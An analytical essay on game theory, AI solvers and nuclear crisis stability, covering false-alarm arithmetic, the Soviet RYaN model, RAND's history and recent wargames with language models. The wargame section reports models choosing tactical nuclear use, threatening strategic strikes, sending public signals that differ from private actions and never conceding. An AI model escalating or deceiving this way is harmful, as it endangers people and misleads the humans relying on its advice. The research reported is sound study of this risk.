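Suppose the rival puts the chance of an attack during a crisis at 1%. Its warning system detects 90% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of crises without one. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

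0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) = 48%

The rival would wait out the false alarm with its old threshold of 71%, but the state's purchase has lowered that threshold to 45%, so the rival would strike and start a war.

The state should now raise its own estimate of the chance of being attacked. If that estimate was also 1%, the rival's false alarms raise it to about 2%. If the state has a similar warning system, an alarm would then mean a 65% chance of a real attack. That is still below the state's threshold of 71%, but if the rival had bought accurate missiles too, the state's threshold would also be 45% and the state would strike. One side's fear raises the other's, much as in the arms-race model.

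A leader who has time to check a second, independent sensor with the same error rates can avoid most of the danger from false alarms. If that sensor shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 48% to 8%. If it confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 99%.

### When both sides use solvers

In a zero-sum game, the solver's guarantee holds whether or not the rival has a solver too. In the wait-or-strike game, each side's beliefs about the other's program matter. If both governments knew that both programs chose the equilibrium with the least damage, each could expect the other to wait. But a government that knows only that its rival has bought software for planning attacks may become more afraid.

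Errors in the two simulators could also add up. Each program is likely to choose an attack plan that its simulator overrates, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose that striking a waiting rival would bring a loss of 5, but the simulator estimates a loss of 2. The program would then recommend striking when the chance of a rival attack exceeded 50%, instead of 71%. If the error made the strike look like even a small gain, the program would recommend attacking a rival that was certain to wait. Two states with similar simulators could make this mistake at the same time, and each would have more reason to fear the other.

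Faster analysis can give leaders more or less time to decide. It helps if a government uses the minutes saved to check a second sensor or telephone the other side, but it does harm if it lets the rival prepare an attack sooner or if commanders come to expect an answer as soon as the program produces one. A review by a White House advisory board, discussed below, estimated that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s might have had no more than ten minutes to respond after confirming an attack. In that time they would have had to confer, agree and issue orders, probably while moving to a bunker. A solver could not have made up for the lack of time to check whether the warning was true.

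There is little evidence on how AI adoption affects these fears. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to change the perceived risk of escalation, but it predicts that states will attack the networks that connect a rival's sensors, commanders and weapons. In the wait-or-strike game, such an attack could be dangerous even if its purpose were limited, because it might disable the second sensor just when a leader needed it.

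Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They note that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. AI may therefore first affect escalation through conventional war plans that alarm a nuclear-armed rival, long before a program advises anyone on nuclear use.

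### Threats that a leader may refuse to carry out

In some solutions to deterrence games, a leader carries out a threat with a certain probability. In the crisis game, a commitment to stand firm 20% of the time deters a rival that backs down only if the risk is above 10%. But suppose the rival thinks that a leader randomly assigned to stand firm would do so only 40% of the time. The rival then expects a risk of 8% and does better by standing firm.

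A defender loses nothing by following the dice in the two-target game, but a leader whose rival has stood firm would lose 10 by following them and only 1 by yielding. That leader would still want to reconsider, despite Williams's defence of dice.

A government could announce a larger threat to allow for its leader's doubts. With 40% obedience, an announced probability above 25% would be enough. But if the rival underestimated the leader's obedience, war would be more likely than planned.

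A government could instead let a machine carry out the draw. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But the machine would also carry out the threat after a false alarm or a misjudged payoff. In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step with much work left to do. A state that promises human control gives up some of the credibility that automation might offer, but keeps a chance to stop a mistake.

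### Finding a way out

Better analysis could also calm a crisis. A solver given both sides' real losses could show leaders that waiting is a stable outcome. It could also show how much fear would upset that outcome and which purchases or alerts would make the crisis worse. It might even find a move that lets the sides step back from war.

Suppose the state can visibly take some accurate missiles off alert, which reduces the rival's loss from a surprise strike to 7. The rival would then lose less by waiting than by striking, even if it were certain of an attack, so it waits and the crisis ends without loss. A solver that is given this move and the right payoffs for both sides will find this way out of the crisis. The zero-sum simulator described above would score the move as a loss, because having fewer missiles on alert makes a surprise strike by the state less effective.

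Analysis has discouraged war before. In 1968, a pessimistic Defence Ministry study of what nuclear war would do to the country gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. A study of only which side would fare better can instead encourage war, and the Soviet government built a computer model to address a version of that question.

### The Soviet score

The main American account of this model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed the model in the 1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The review calls the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", but historians usually write RYaN.

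According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model used 40,000 weighted data items, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret economic figures. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

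The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its experts thought a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, though they would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to the Board, one of the model's purposes was to warn when the Soviet position had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified.

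VRYAN added up measures of strength rather than solving a game. Its analysts assumed that an American government with a decisive lead might attack, so they treated Soviet weakness as evidence of American intentions. In the wait-or-strike game, a side that is sure its rival will wait has no reason to strike, even if it would do more damage than it suffered. The Soviet analysts needed an estimate of what an American president would expect to lose by attacking, which they couldn't get from a ratio of 45 to 100.

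The Soviet Union had real weaknesses. Its bombers were not on alert, most of its missile submarines were in port, and its leaders knew from spies that the US Navy could track many of those at sea. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviets could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their war aims. The Board thought that a score that seemed scientifically precise might have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. It thought such a score would be particularly dangerous when combined with a military doctrine that favoured striking first when an attack seemed imminent.

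In 1981 the KGB also began a worldwide search for signs that an attack was coming. Yuri Andropov, then its head, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Officers abroad had orders to watch for government evacuations, military mobilisation and unusual movements of gold and valuable paintings. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) lists other signs, including full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

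Many of these indicators also appear in peacetime. If each of the 292 on the final list had a 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about three would appear per week on average, and a week with none would be rare. The Board described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

The supposed climax came in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, but the American officers in charge did not raise their own alert in response. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

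American intelligence analysts dismissed Soviet fears as propaganda in their 1984 estimates. The Board criticised them for settling on one confident interpretation. It recommended that they set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was and how much damage wrongly rejecting it would do. This is useful advice for anyone modelling a rival. Ignoring genuine Soviet fear would have been the most dangerous mistake, even if analysts had thought it the least likely explanation.

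### How far historians accept the war scare

Historians agree that RYaN existed and that Soviet officials worried about a surprise attack, but they disagree about how close those worries came to causing a war. The CIA (1997) judged that the fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda, while the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes that they were both. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) used newly released documents to argue that the two sides came closer to nuclear war than even many officials had known.

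Miles makes the main case against this view, using archives in former Warsaw Pact countries. He found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that intelligence services argued about its indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, a senior KGB official told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project had yet to be made. The head of East German foreign intelligence called it a "burdensome waste of time".

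Much of the evidence for the near miss comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Miles points out that the 1997 CIA study also relied on Gordievsky's published testimony, and that he said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. The Board had interviewed American and British officials but no Soviet ones. Miles also notes that the scholars who make the most use of Eastern sources reject the near-miss account most strongly.

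Soviet archives are still largely closed, so this doesn't settle what every leader thought. Miles's evidence also mainly concerns the warning indicators, while the Board described a score that the KGB was already calculating. But the Board said it was unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, and it found no evidence of war plans tied to the results. RYaN is therefore good evidence that a government may build a model on its own fears and set a danger threshold for its results, but weak evidence that a model nearly started a war.

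Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's findings on RYaN but doubts that Able Archer was much of a test of nuclear stability, because Soviet observers had seen similar exercises every year. A false alarm in September 1983 may have been a better test. A Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Torigian suggests the Soviets may have been slow to believe their warning systems because they thought an attack politically unlikely.

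The earlier calculation shows why that belief would matter. If the officer had put the chance of an attack at 0.1% instead of 1%, the same alarm would have raised it to only 8%. A model that repeatedly forecasts a rising chance of attack can therefore do harm even if it never recommends attacking, because it makes officials more likely to believe the next alarm.

The scare may also have helped to calm relations. Torigian notes that President Reagan's diaries suggest he sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed the Soviets were afraid. Learning that the other side is frightened can lead a government towards restraint, which is one of the better arguments for telling leaders how their own forces look to a rival.

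### Language models in nuclear crises

Recent experiments on AI and escalation mostly use language models. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had them choose actions for countries in simulated conflicts, and found that several tended to escalate. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts, responded strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and did not adjust meaningfully to different kinds of opponent.

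Payne's own study is longer and more detailed. He ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The signal did not have to match the action. The models chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

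Every game involved nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. The table shows how often each model crossed four thresholds. The percentages correspond to 14 appearances for each model, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
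| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The rates are higher when counted by game rather than by player. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and strategic threats in 76%. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

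No model ever chose any of the eight options on the list for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Their mildest choice was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against the others. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation on the next. But GPT-5.2's past behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do when facing defeat with almost no time left. It chose a nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

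Other simulations have had less violent results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a set of simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found even more restraint until they changed the rules.

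League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had language models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways to de-escalate, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

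### Disposition or game design

Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of their training data. The best-known works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely become training data.

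Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a co-author of the earlier Rivera study, said of the models, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." According to The Decoder, she and her team also think the training data is the root cause, though she said they don't really know why it happens.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game instead. Payne's games support this in one respect. GPT-5.2's rate of tactical nuclear use differed by 83 percentage points between games with and without a deadline, while the overall rates of the three models differed by only 22 points. Every game also ended with a winner, so players could not aim for a peaceful draw, and a player that made a concession risked losing.

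Neither comparison isolates a single cause. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. League and Dawson ran each of their versions only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players wrote their own moves and, in the first two versions, chose their own goals. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

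A model's disposition probably matters too. In the same set of games, Claude often threatened strategic strikes but never chose all-out war, while Gemini did. Both explanations can be true. A model may look for a compromise when it has no particular goal, then fall back on the coercive strategies in its training data when a user tells it to win. League and Dawson's results fit this combined explanation as well as they fit the one League and Dawson give.

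League and Dawson propose an experiment to test how much a study's rules affect escalation. Researchers would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and separately vary whether players choose moves from a list or write their own, and whether they are given goals or set their own. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. If escalation appeared only when players were given a goal, the earlier results would reflect the studies' rules more than the models.

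Running more games would not reveal a bias that every copy of a model shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, for example, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A thousand such games would give a very precise estimate of a habit copied from history. To detect the habit, researchers need to compare the model's choices with something outside the model. League and Dawson suggest computed equilibria, historical decisions and human players.

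### What carries over to solvers

The language models in these experiments were not equilibrium solvers, so their rates of nuclear use can't predict how often a solver would recommend it. Panda and Reddie add that such games are evidence about language models, not human leaders. They also criticise the idea that a wargame is a search for the best strategy, and see its purpose as studying how people make decisions under pressure.

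A solver isn't trained on writing about strategy, so a shortage of writing about de-escalation can't bias its calculation directly. Its advice depends on the moves and payoffs that analysts supply. In the wait-or-strike game, waiting is an equilibrium if the payoffs reflect the real losses, but striking is always the best move if they reflect only relative damage. In the wargames, telling Red to settle the dispute on its own terms may have had much the same effect, by rewarding victory without a matching penalty for destruction. This is the wargames' most useful lesson for anyone building a solver, although League and Dawson ran so few games that it is only a hypothesis.

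A large penalty for war in the payoffs is necessary but may not be enough to prevent escalation. Ganzfried's naval standoff had such a penalty but no de-escalatory moves, and the ships still fought about a fifth of the time. The language models in Payne's games had de-escalatory moves available but didn't use them. The designers of Ganzfried's solver could address the problem by adding such moves, but nobody yet knows how to correct it in the language models.

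A language model's tendencies could still affect a solver's advice if analysts used the model to list the moves, estimate the rival's payoffs or explain the results to a commander. A model trained on decades of public threats might overestimate the rival's resolve, and the resulting payoff would look like any other number in the table. The Air Force's WarMatrix diagram already shows language models and game-theory tools in the same system.

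Language models might also help a solver by suggesting moves that no analyst listed. League and Dawson's players found off-ramps when they could write their own moves. Analysts could check that the models' suggestions are possible, add them to a game, and use the solver to test whether a rival would have reason to accept them.

None of these wargames measured how a solver's advice affects a human leader's decisions. Researchers could give some teams the advice and others only the underlying intelligence, then compare how often they escalate. They could also show half of the advised teams how each option changes the rival's threshold for striking first, and test whether that information makes those teams more willing to wait.

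## Game theory at RAND and what nuclear strategists took from it

RAND's history is a partial substitute for such an experiment. From 1946 the US Air Force paid RAND to study air warfare, and RAND soon employed or consulted many of the leading game theorists in the United States. Their work shows which military games they could solve and how much of their research influenced nuclear policy.

### A science of warfare

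RAND began as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948. John Williams, who headed its mathematics department and later wrote *The Compleat Strategyst*, thought scientists had solved enough small military problems during the Second World War to justify treating the whole art of war scientifically. Game theory looked like the right tool. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, points out that a single nuclear exchange between two enemies seemed to match the simplest game in the theory, which has two players, opposed payoffs and one round. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, quotes a Pentagon analyst who hoped in 1949 that the theory would work, just as officials had hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would.

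John von Neumann, who founded game theory, advised RAND, and Lloyd Shapley, Melvin Dresher, John Nash and Kenneth Arrow did research there or under its sponsorship. Today's solvers still use several methods from RAND, including fictitious play. George Dantzig, who was at first a consultant, developed the simplex method for linear programming, which can solve any zero-sum payoff table exactly. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming solves a problem with many stages by working backwards from the last one.

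In 1953 Shapley defined stochastic games, in which each pair of moves determines a payoff and the odds of each possible next position. He proved that if there is always some chance that play will stop, every position has a value, and each side has a best plan that depends only on the current position. The Isthia campaign model is a game of this kind.

### Duels and air campaigns

Much of the early military work concerned duels. According to O'Neill, the pressing question was when a fighter should open fire on an atomic bomber, and when the bomber should fire back.

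Suppose two aircraft approach each other with one shot apiece, and the chance of a hit rises steadily from 0 at long range to 1 at point-blank range. A pilot scores 1 for destroying the other aircraft and loses 1 if the other destroys his. If each can tell when the other has fired, a pilot who fires first and misses will be destroyed, because the other can wait until point-blank range to shoot. When the chance of a hit is a, firing first scores an average of a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, and letting the other fire first scores 1 − 2a. Waiting is better until a reaches 1/2 and firing is better after that, so both pilots should fire when a reaches 1/2.

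If neither player can tell when the other has fired, an opponent could exploit a plan of always firing at the same range, so both have to randomise the range. Under the best plan, a player never fires while the chance of a hit is below 1/3, and fires before the halfway point five times in eight.

In the late 1950s Dresher and his colleague Selmer Johnson studied a timing problem for the first intercontinental missiles, which crews had to raise out of their shelters before launch. A missile was easier to destroy in the open. The defender chose when to fire, and the attacker chose when its warheads would arrive. By 1962 the United States had begun deploying missiles that fired directly from their silos, so the problem became somewhat less relevant.

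RAND's theorists also solved a series of games about tactical air campaigns, in which each side repeatedly divides its aircraft between attacking the enemy's air force and supporting its own army. *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign* (Dresher, 1954) derives the best tactics from the rates at which aircraft destroy one another. *A Tactical Air Game* (Fulkerson and Johnson, 1957) solves a version in which those rates are the same for both sides.

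To illustrate the solution, suppose two air forces, each with 100 aircraft, fly five strikes. On each strike, an aircraft can either support the army, which scores 1 point, or attack enemy airfields, which destroys an average of 0.4 enemy aircraft. The destroyed aircraft still complete that strike but fly no later ones. Each side wants to outscore the other by as much as possible.

On the last strike, destroying enemy aircraft gains nothing, so every aircraft should support the army. On the fourth strike, an aircraft that attacks airfields prevents only 0.4 of a later enemy sortie, which is worth less than the 1 it could score immediately by supporting the army. Repeating this calculation for each earlier strike gives the value of an aircraft at every stage.

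| Strike | Value of an aircraft that survives it | Gain from supporting the army | Gain from attacking airfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both sides should therefore attack airfields on the first two strikes and support their armies on the last three. Each side has 36 aircraft left by the third strike and scores 108 in total. If one side instead supported its army on all five strikes, it would score 220, but the other would keep all its aircraft and score 300.

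*A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) added a third task, air defence, which reduces the damage from enemy attacks on the air force. *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (1960) separated bombers from fighters. It too found that both sides should use all their aircraft to support their armies in the last strikes.

This answers a real military question, but to use it a commander must know roughly how many strikes are left. The payoff is also zero-sum, so the model scores a draw whether each army gets 108 sorties or the 500 it would get if both sides left the airfields alone.

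### Why the enthusiasm faded

Dalkey recalled in 1964 that military work on game theory had dwindled to very little. One cause was that general nuclear war is not zero-sum. The other was that nobody had found a powerful method for computing the best strategies in complex games. A game in which both sides attacked and defended seemed hopeless to solve even with the best computers. For one theatre air-war game, RAND's analysts ran a large sample of strategies for each side on an IBM 701 and picked the good ones by inspection. They could solve only a simplified form of the game mathematically.

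Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, said, "For our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing." Methods such as counterfactual regret minimization have since removed much of the technical obstacle to applying it, but they haven't changed the payoffs of a nuclear war.

Those payoffs were hard to define for a country, which isn't a person with preferences of its own. In 1948 the philosopher Olaf Helmer asked Arrow how game theory could then treat the United States or the Soviet Union as a player. Arrow thought economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him to write an explanation. That work led to *Social Choice and Individual Values*, which proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Analysts can still assign payoffs to a government, but they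 can't assume that its officials' preferences combine into a consistent ranking.

In 1959 Herbert Goldhamer, Andrew Marshall and Nathan Leites tried to draw a game tree for a policy of attacking Soviet weapons. They polled other RAND strategists to estimate how the Soviets would value various outcomes of a nuclear war. O'Neill considers this probably the most influential analysis of a specific military situation. Nobody could have solved the game, however, because the tree left out some payoffs and probabilities, including the payoff for an American surrender.

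In another well-known analysis, from the 1950s, O. G. Haywood modelled the German defeat near Avranches in 1944 as a game in which the American commander had to anticipate the enemy's move. Documents released later showed that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's order, so the commander had not needed to guess.

Dalkey thought the pessimism had gone too far. He began with the usual argument that nuclear war must end in mutual destruction. That argument rests on the assumption that neither side can destroy enough enemy weapons to protect its own cities and industry.

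| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks weapons | Roughly even | Red wins, Blue suffers catastrophe |
| Blue attacks cities and industry | Blue wins, Red suffers catastrophe | Both suffer catastrophe |

Attacking cities is better for Blue if Red attacks weapons, and no worse if Red attacks cities. The same is true for Red, so both attack cities.

Dalkey then let each side divide its forces between the two kinds of target. He also assumed that the closer a side's own damage came to the catastrophic level, the less willing it would be to accept more in exchange for damaging the enemy. In his symmetrical example, each side sends 37.5% of its force against the other's weapons, and neither suffers catastrophic damage. Neither can gain by changing only its own allocation. The example shows how much the advice can depend on an assumption about what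 leaders fear. Dalkey warned that the payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification, and he wanted more detailed models to test the results.

### From games to systems analysis

RAND put much more of its effort into systems analysis, which compares whole weapon systems by their cost and performance, than into game theory. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, contrast it with the operations research of the Second World War. Wartime analysts studied questions such as how many ships to put in a convoy. They had a definite objective, knew their own equipment and knew the enemy's fairly well. A systems analyst had to design forces for five to 15 years ahead, decide how they might be used, and sometimes work out what the objective should be.

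According to Kahn and Mann, almost any honest and technically competent person could produce something worthwhile in wartime, but such people often did badly at systems analysis. Kahn and Mann gave game theory only one of the 14 chapters in their planned book. Of the 20 other lectures in the course they taught for the Air Force, one was on game theory, given by Dresher.

They called the result of systems analysis a "considered opinion". Unlike an intuitive judgement, it comes with explicit reasoning, so the audience has some chance of reaching their own conclusion. The opinion's value still depends on who gives it.

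### Paxson's bombers

Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who had worked in the same wartime group as Williams, led RAND's first large systems analysis. His team finished it soon after the United States discovered in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. They calculated results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage to Soviet targets per dollar. The answer was a huge fleet of cheap turboprops, propeller aircraft powered by gas turbines.

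Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, hated Paxson's calculation. According to Hounshell, they wanted a bomber that would dramatically outperform existing aircraft, but in the calculation performance mattered only if it increased the damage done per dollar.

The Air Force had already dropped turboprops for its own new heavy bomber, the B-52. *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* (Mandeles, 1998) describes Boeing's 1948 comparison of turboprop and jet designs. The turboprop could fly 8,000 miles and reach 500 miles an hour near the target. The jet could fly only 6,750 miles, but it could reach 536 miles an hour and fly higher. The turboprop engine was also proving complicated and slow to develop. That October, Colonel Pete Warden asked Boeing's engineers to propose a jet instead. They worked in a Dayton hotel and returned after the weekend with a balsa model and a 33-page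 proposal for a swept-wing bomber with eight jet engines.

Paxson's study was also weak because it assumed the campaign would be a single strike and ignored the shortage of material for atomic bombs. Suppose a budget buys either 1,000 cheap bombers, half of which would reach their targets, or 400 fast ones, of which 80% would. With a bomb for every aircraft, the cheap fleet delivers 500 bombs and the fast fleet 320. With only 200 bombs, and only the aircraft carrying them flying, the cheap fleet delivers 100 and the fast fleet 160. The cheap fleet also loses 100 crews instead of 40, and a calculation in dollars may count those losses mainly as a training cost.

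The underlying difficulty was deciding what to optimise, which RAND's staff called the specification problem. A second broad study, on air defence, also failed to produce a workable theory. In 1951 RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions, an approach Hitch called suboptimisation.

The Air Force had its own reasons for accepting or rejecting analysis. Mandeles found that officers at headquarters used other RAND reports uncritically when they wanted to argue for a new competition to replace the B-52 design. Engineers at the Air Materiel Command, who managed the project, identified the reports' faulty premises.

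### Wohlstetter's bases

Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases succeeded where Paxson's work had failed. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) took the planned bombers as given and asked where they should operate from. The main force would have about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles from its base without refuelling, but bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. Under the original plan, most of the force would therefore move to overseas bases when war began.

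Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four ways the bombers could fight: from bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refuelling by tanker aircraft, or from the United States with brief stops overseas to refuel.

The study then considered how the Soviets might attack each arrangement. Overseas bases would get too little warning for bombers to escape, and a few atomic bombs on each could destroy most of the aircraft there. Bases at home were also vulnerable. If the Soviets used 120 bombs in a surprise attack on the bomber force in 1956, they might destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. If there was enough warning to fly the aircraft away, less than 20% would be lost.

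Keeping the bombers at home and refuelling them in the air would protect them better but cost far more. Using tankers to attack a target 3,600 nautical miles away would cost three times as much as an unrefuelled attack at 1,750 nautical miles, and at 5,200 it would cost ten times as much. Destroying 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling overseas. Equipping and supporting a refuelling base would add only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing.

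Soviet air defences could adapt too. If all the bombers took the short northern route from the United States, the Soviets could concentrate their fighters there. Refuelling bases around the edge of the Soviet Union would force the Soviets to spread their fighters out, and would let bombers approach from the south under cover of darkness, when the fighters would be less effective.

Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling. They also wanted a more sensitive alarm, which would send the bombers away from their bases automatically and might go off two or three times a year. Getting the bombers to safety would take priority over preparing them to attack.

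The basing problem has the structure of a three-move game in which the Air Force chooses its bases, the Soviets choose an attack, and the surviving bombers strike back. But the study reached its conclusion by comparing costs and losses, with almost no formal game theory. It covered a range of possible Soviet attacks, and the case against overseas operating bases grew stronger as the attacks grew larger, so planners didn't have to agree on one forecast. The Air Force could also follow the recommendation without giving up the bombers it wanted.

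Hounshell describes Wohlstetter's study as perhaps RAND's most famous systems study, and the one with the greatest effect on Air Force policy up to 1962. The Air Force was already moving towards the system it recommended when the report appeared in April 1954. RAND had presented the findings before then, so the report's date doesn't show how much of the change was due to Wohlstetter.

### Schelling, Ellsberg and small tables

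Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, both economists who worked at RAND, gave strategists concepts that fit in a small table or needed no table. Around 1960 they used such tables to examine when a threat is credible and when a frightened government might strike first.

O'Neill argues that much of this work was not really game theory. In his 1961 work on deterrence, Ellsberg assigned probabilities to the adversary's moves and looked for the best reply. The 71% threshold in the wait-or-strike game comes from a similar calculation. Finding an equilibrium would instead require deriving the adversary's probabilities from the game itself.

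In Schelling's model of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, each side fears that the other might attack irrationally. Schelling examined what happens to the peaceful equilibrium as that fear grows. O'Neill believes this was the first non-trivial game model of international strategy to be published, but he notes that it was elementary and that other writers did not pursue it for years.

Even the game of Chicken came from outside RAND. The philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare in 1957, and Schelling and others took up his analogy. The game's two-by-two table first appeared in 1965, in work by Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and peace activist.

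Schelling's ideas reached the White House. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy read a paper in which Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons in Europe, its aim should be to make the Soviets fear a general war rather than to win the battle. This was his idea of bargaining through shared risk, which he could explain without solving a game. In the same year, Ellsberg helped draft new guidance for American nuclear war plans.

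### The dispute over influence

Accounts of this period often fail to distinguish between the claims that game theory was used to compute American nuclear policy, that it shaped how strategists thought, and that it kept the peace.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz came close to saying that the Kennedy administration used game theory to compute policy when he called it the administration's "operational codebook". O'Neill checked the citations behind such statements and found almost no models that derived a nuclear strategy. Some of the supposed examples were wargames, systems analyses or studies of military tactics. Others compared world politics to poker or chess without analysing either as a game.

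Hedley Bull, a scholar who knew many strategists of the time, wrote in 1967 that the great majority "have made no use at all of game theory". Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research centre, estimated that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but said he could count the pages discussing game theory on one hand. A survey published in 1971 found only two mathematicians among 177 strategists outside government.

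This evidence has gaps, because some of RAND's work on game theory was classified and Brennan was describing a different institution. Political scientists could also have learned from game theory without being mathematicians. O'Neill, a game theorist himself, worried that people were discouraged from doing new work because they believed strategists had already tried the theory and moved on. He accepted that game theory had been useful in places, and named Glenn Kent's study of damage-limiting forces as its most solid contribution to policy. But there is still no convincing example of nuclear strategy as a whole being computed with game theory.

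The claim that game theory shaped strategists' thinking has better support, because Schelling and Ellsberg plainly used it to develop and explain their ideas. Its influence on other strategists is less clear. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in his 1983 history of the nuclear strategists, cited Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable bases as an example of game theory's influence. O'Neill replied that commanders must always have looked at war from the enemy's side. He makes a fair point, although analysts at RAND were especially likely to make a habit of doing so.

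Rapoport argued in 1964 that the existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that abstract reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas. He did not say that strategists had derived their policies from game theory. Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that the strategists' technical methods made political and moral choices look like scientific ones.

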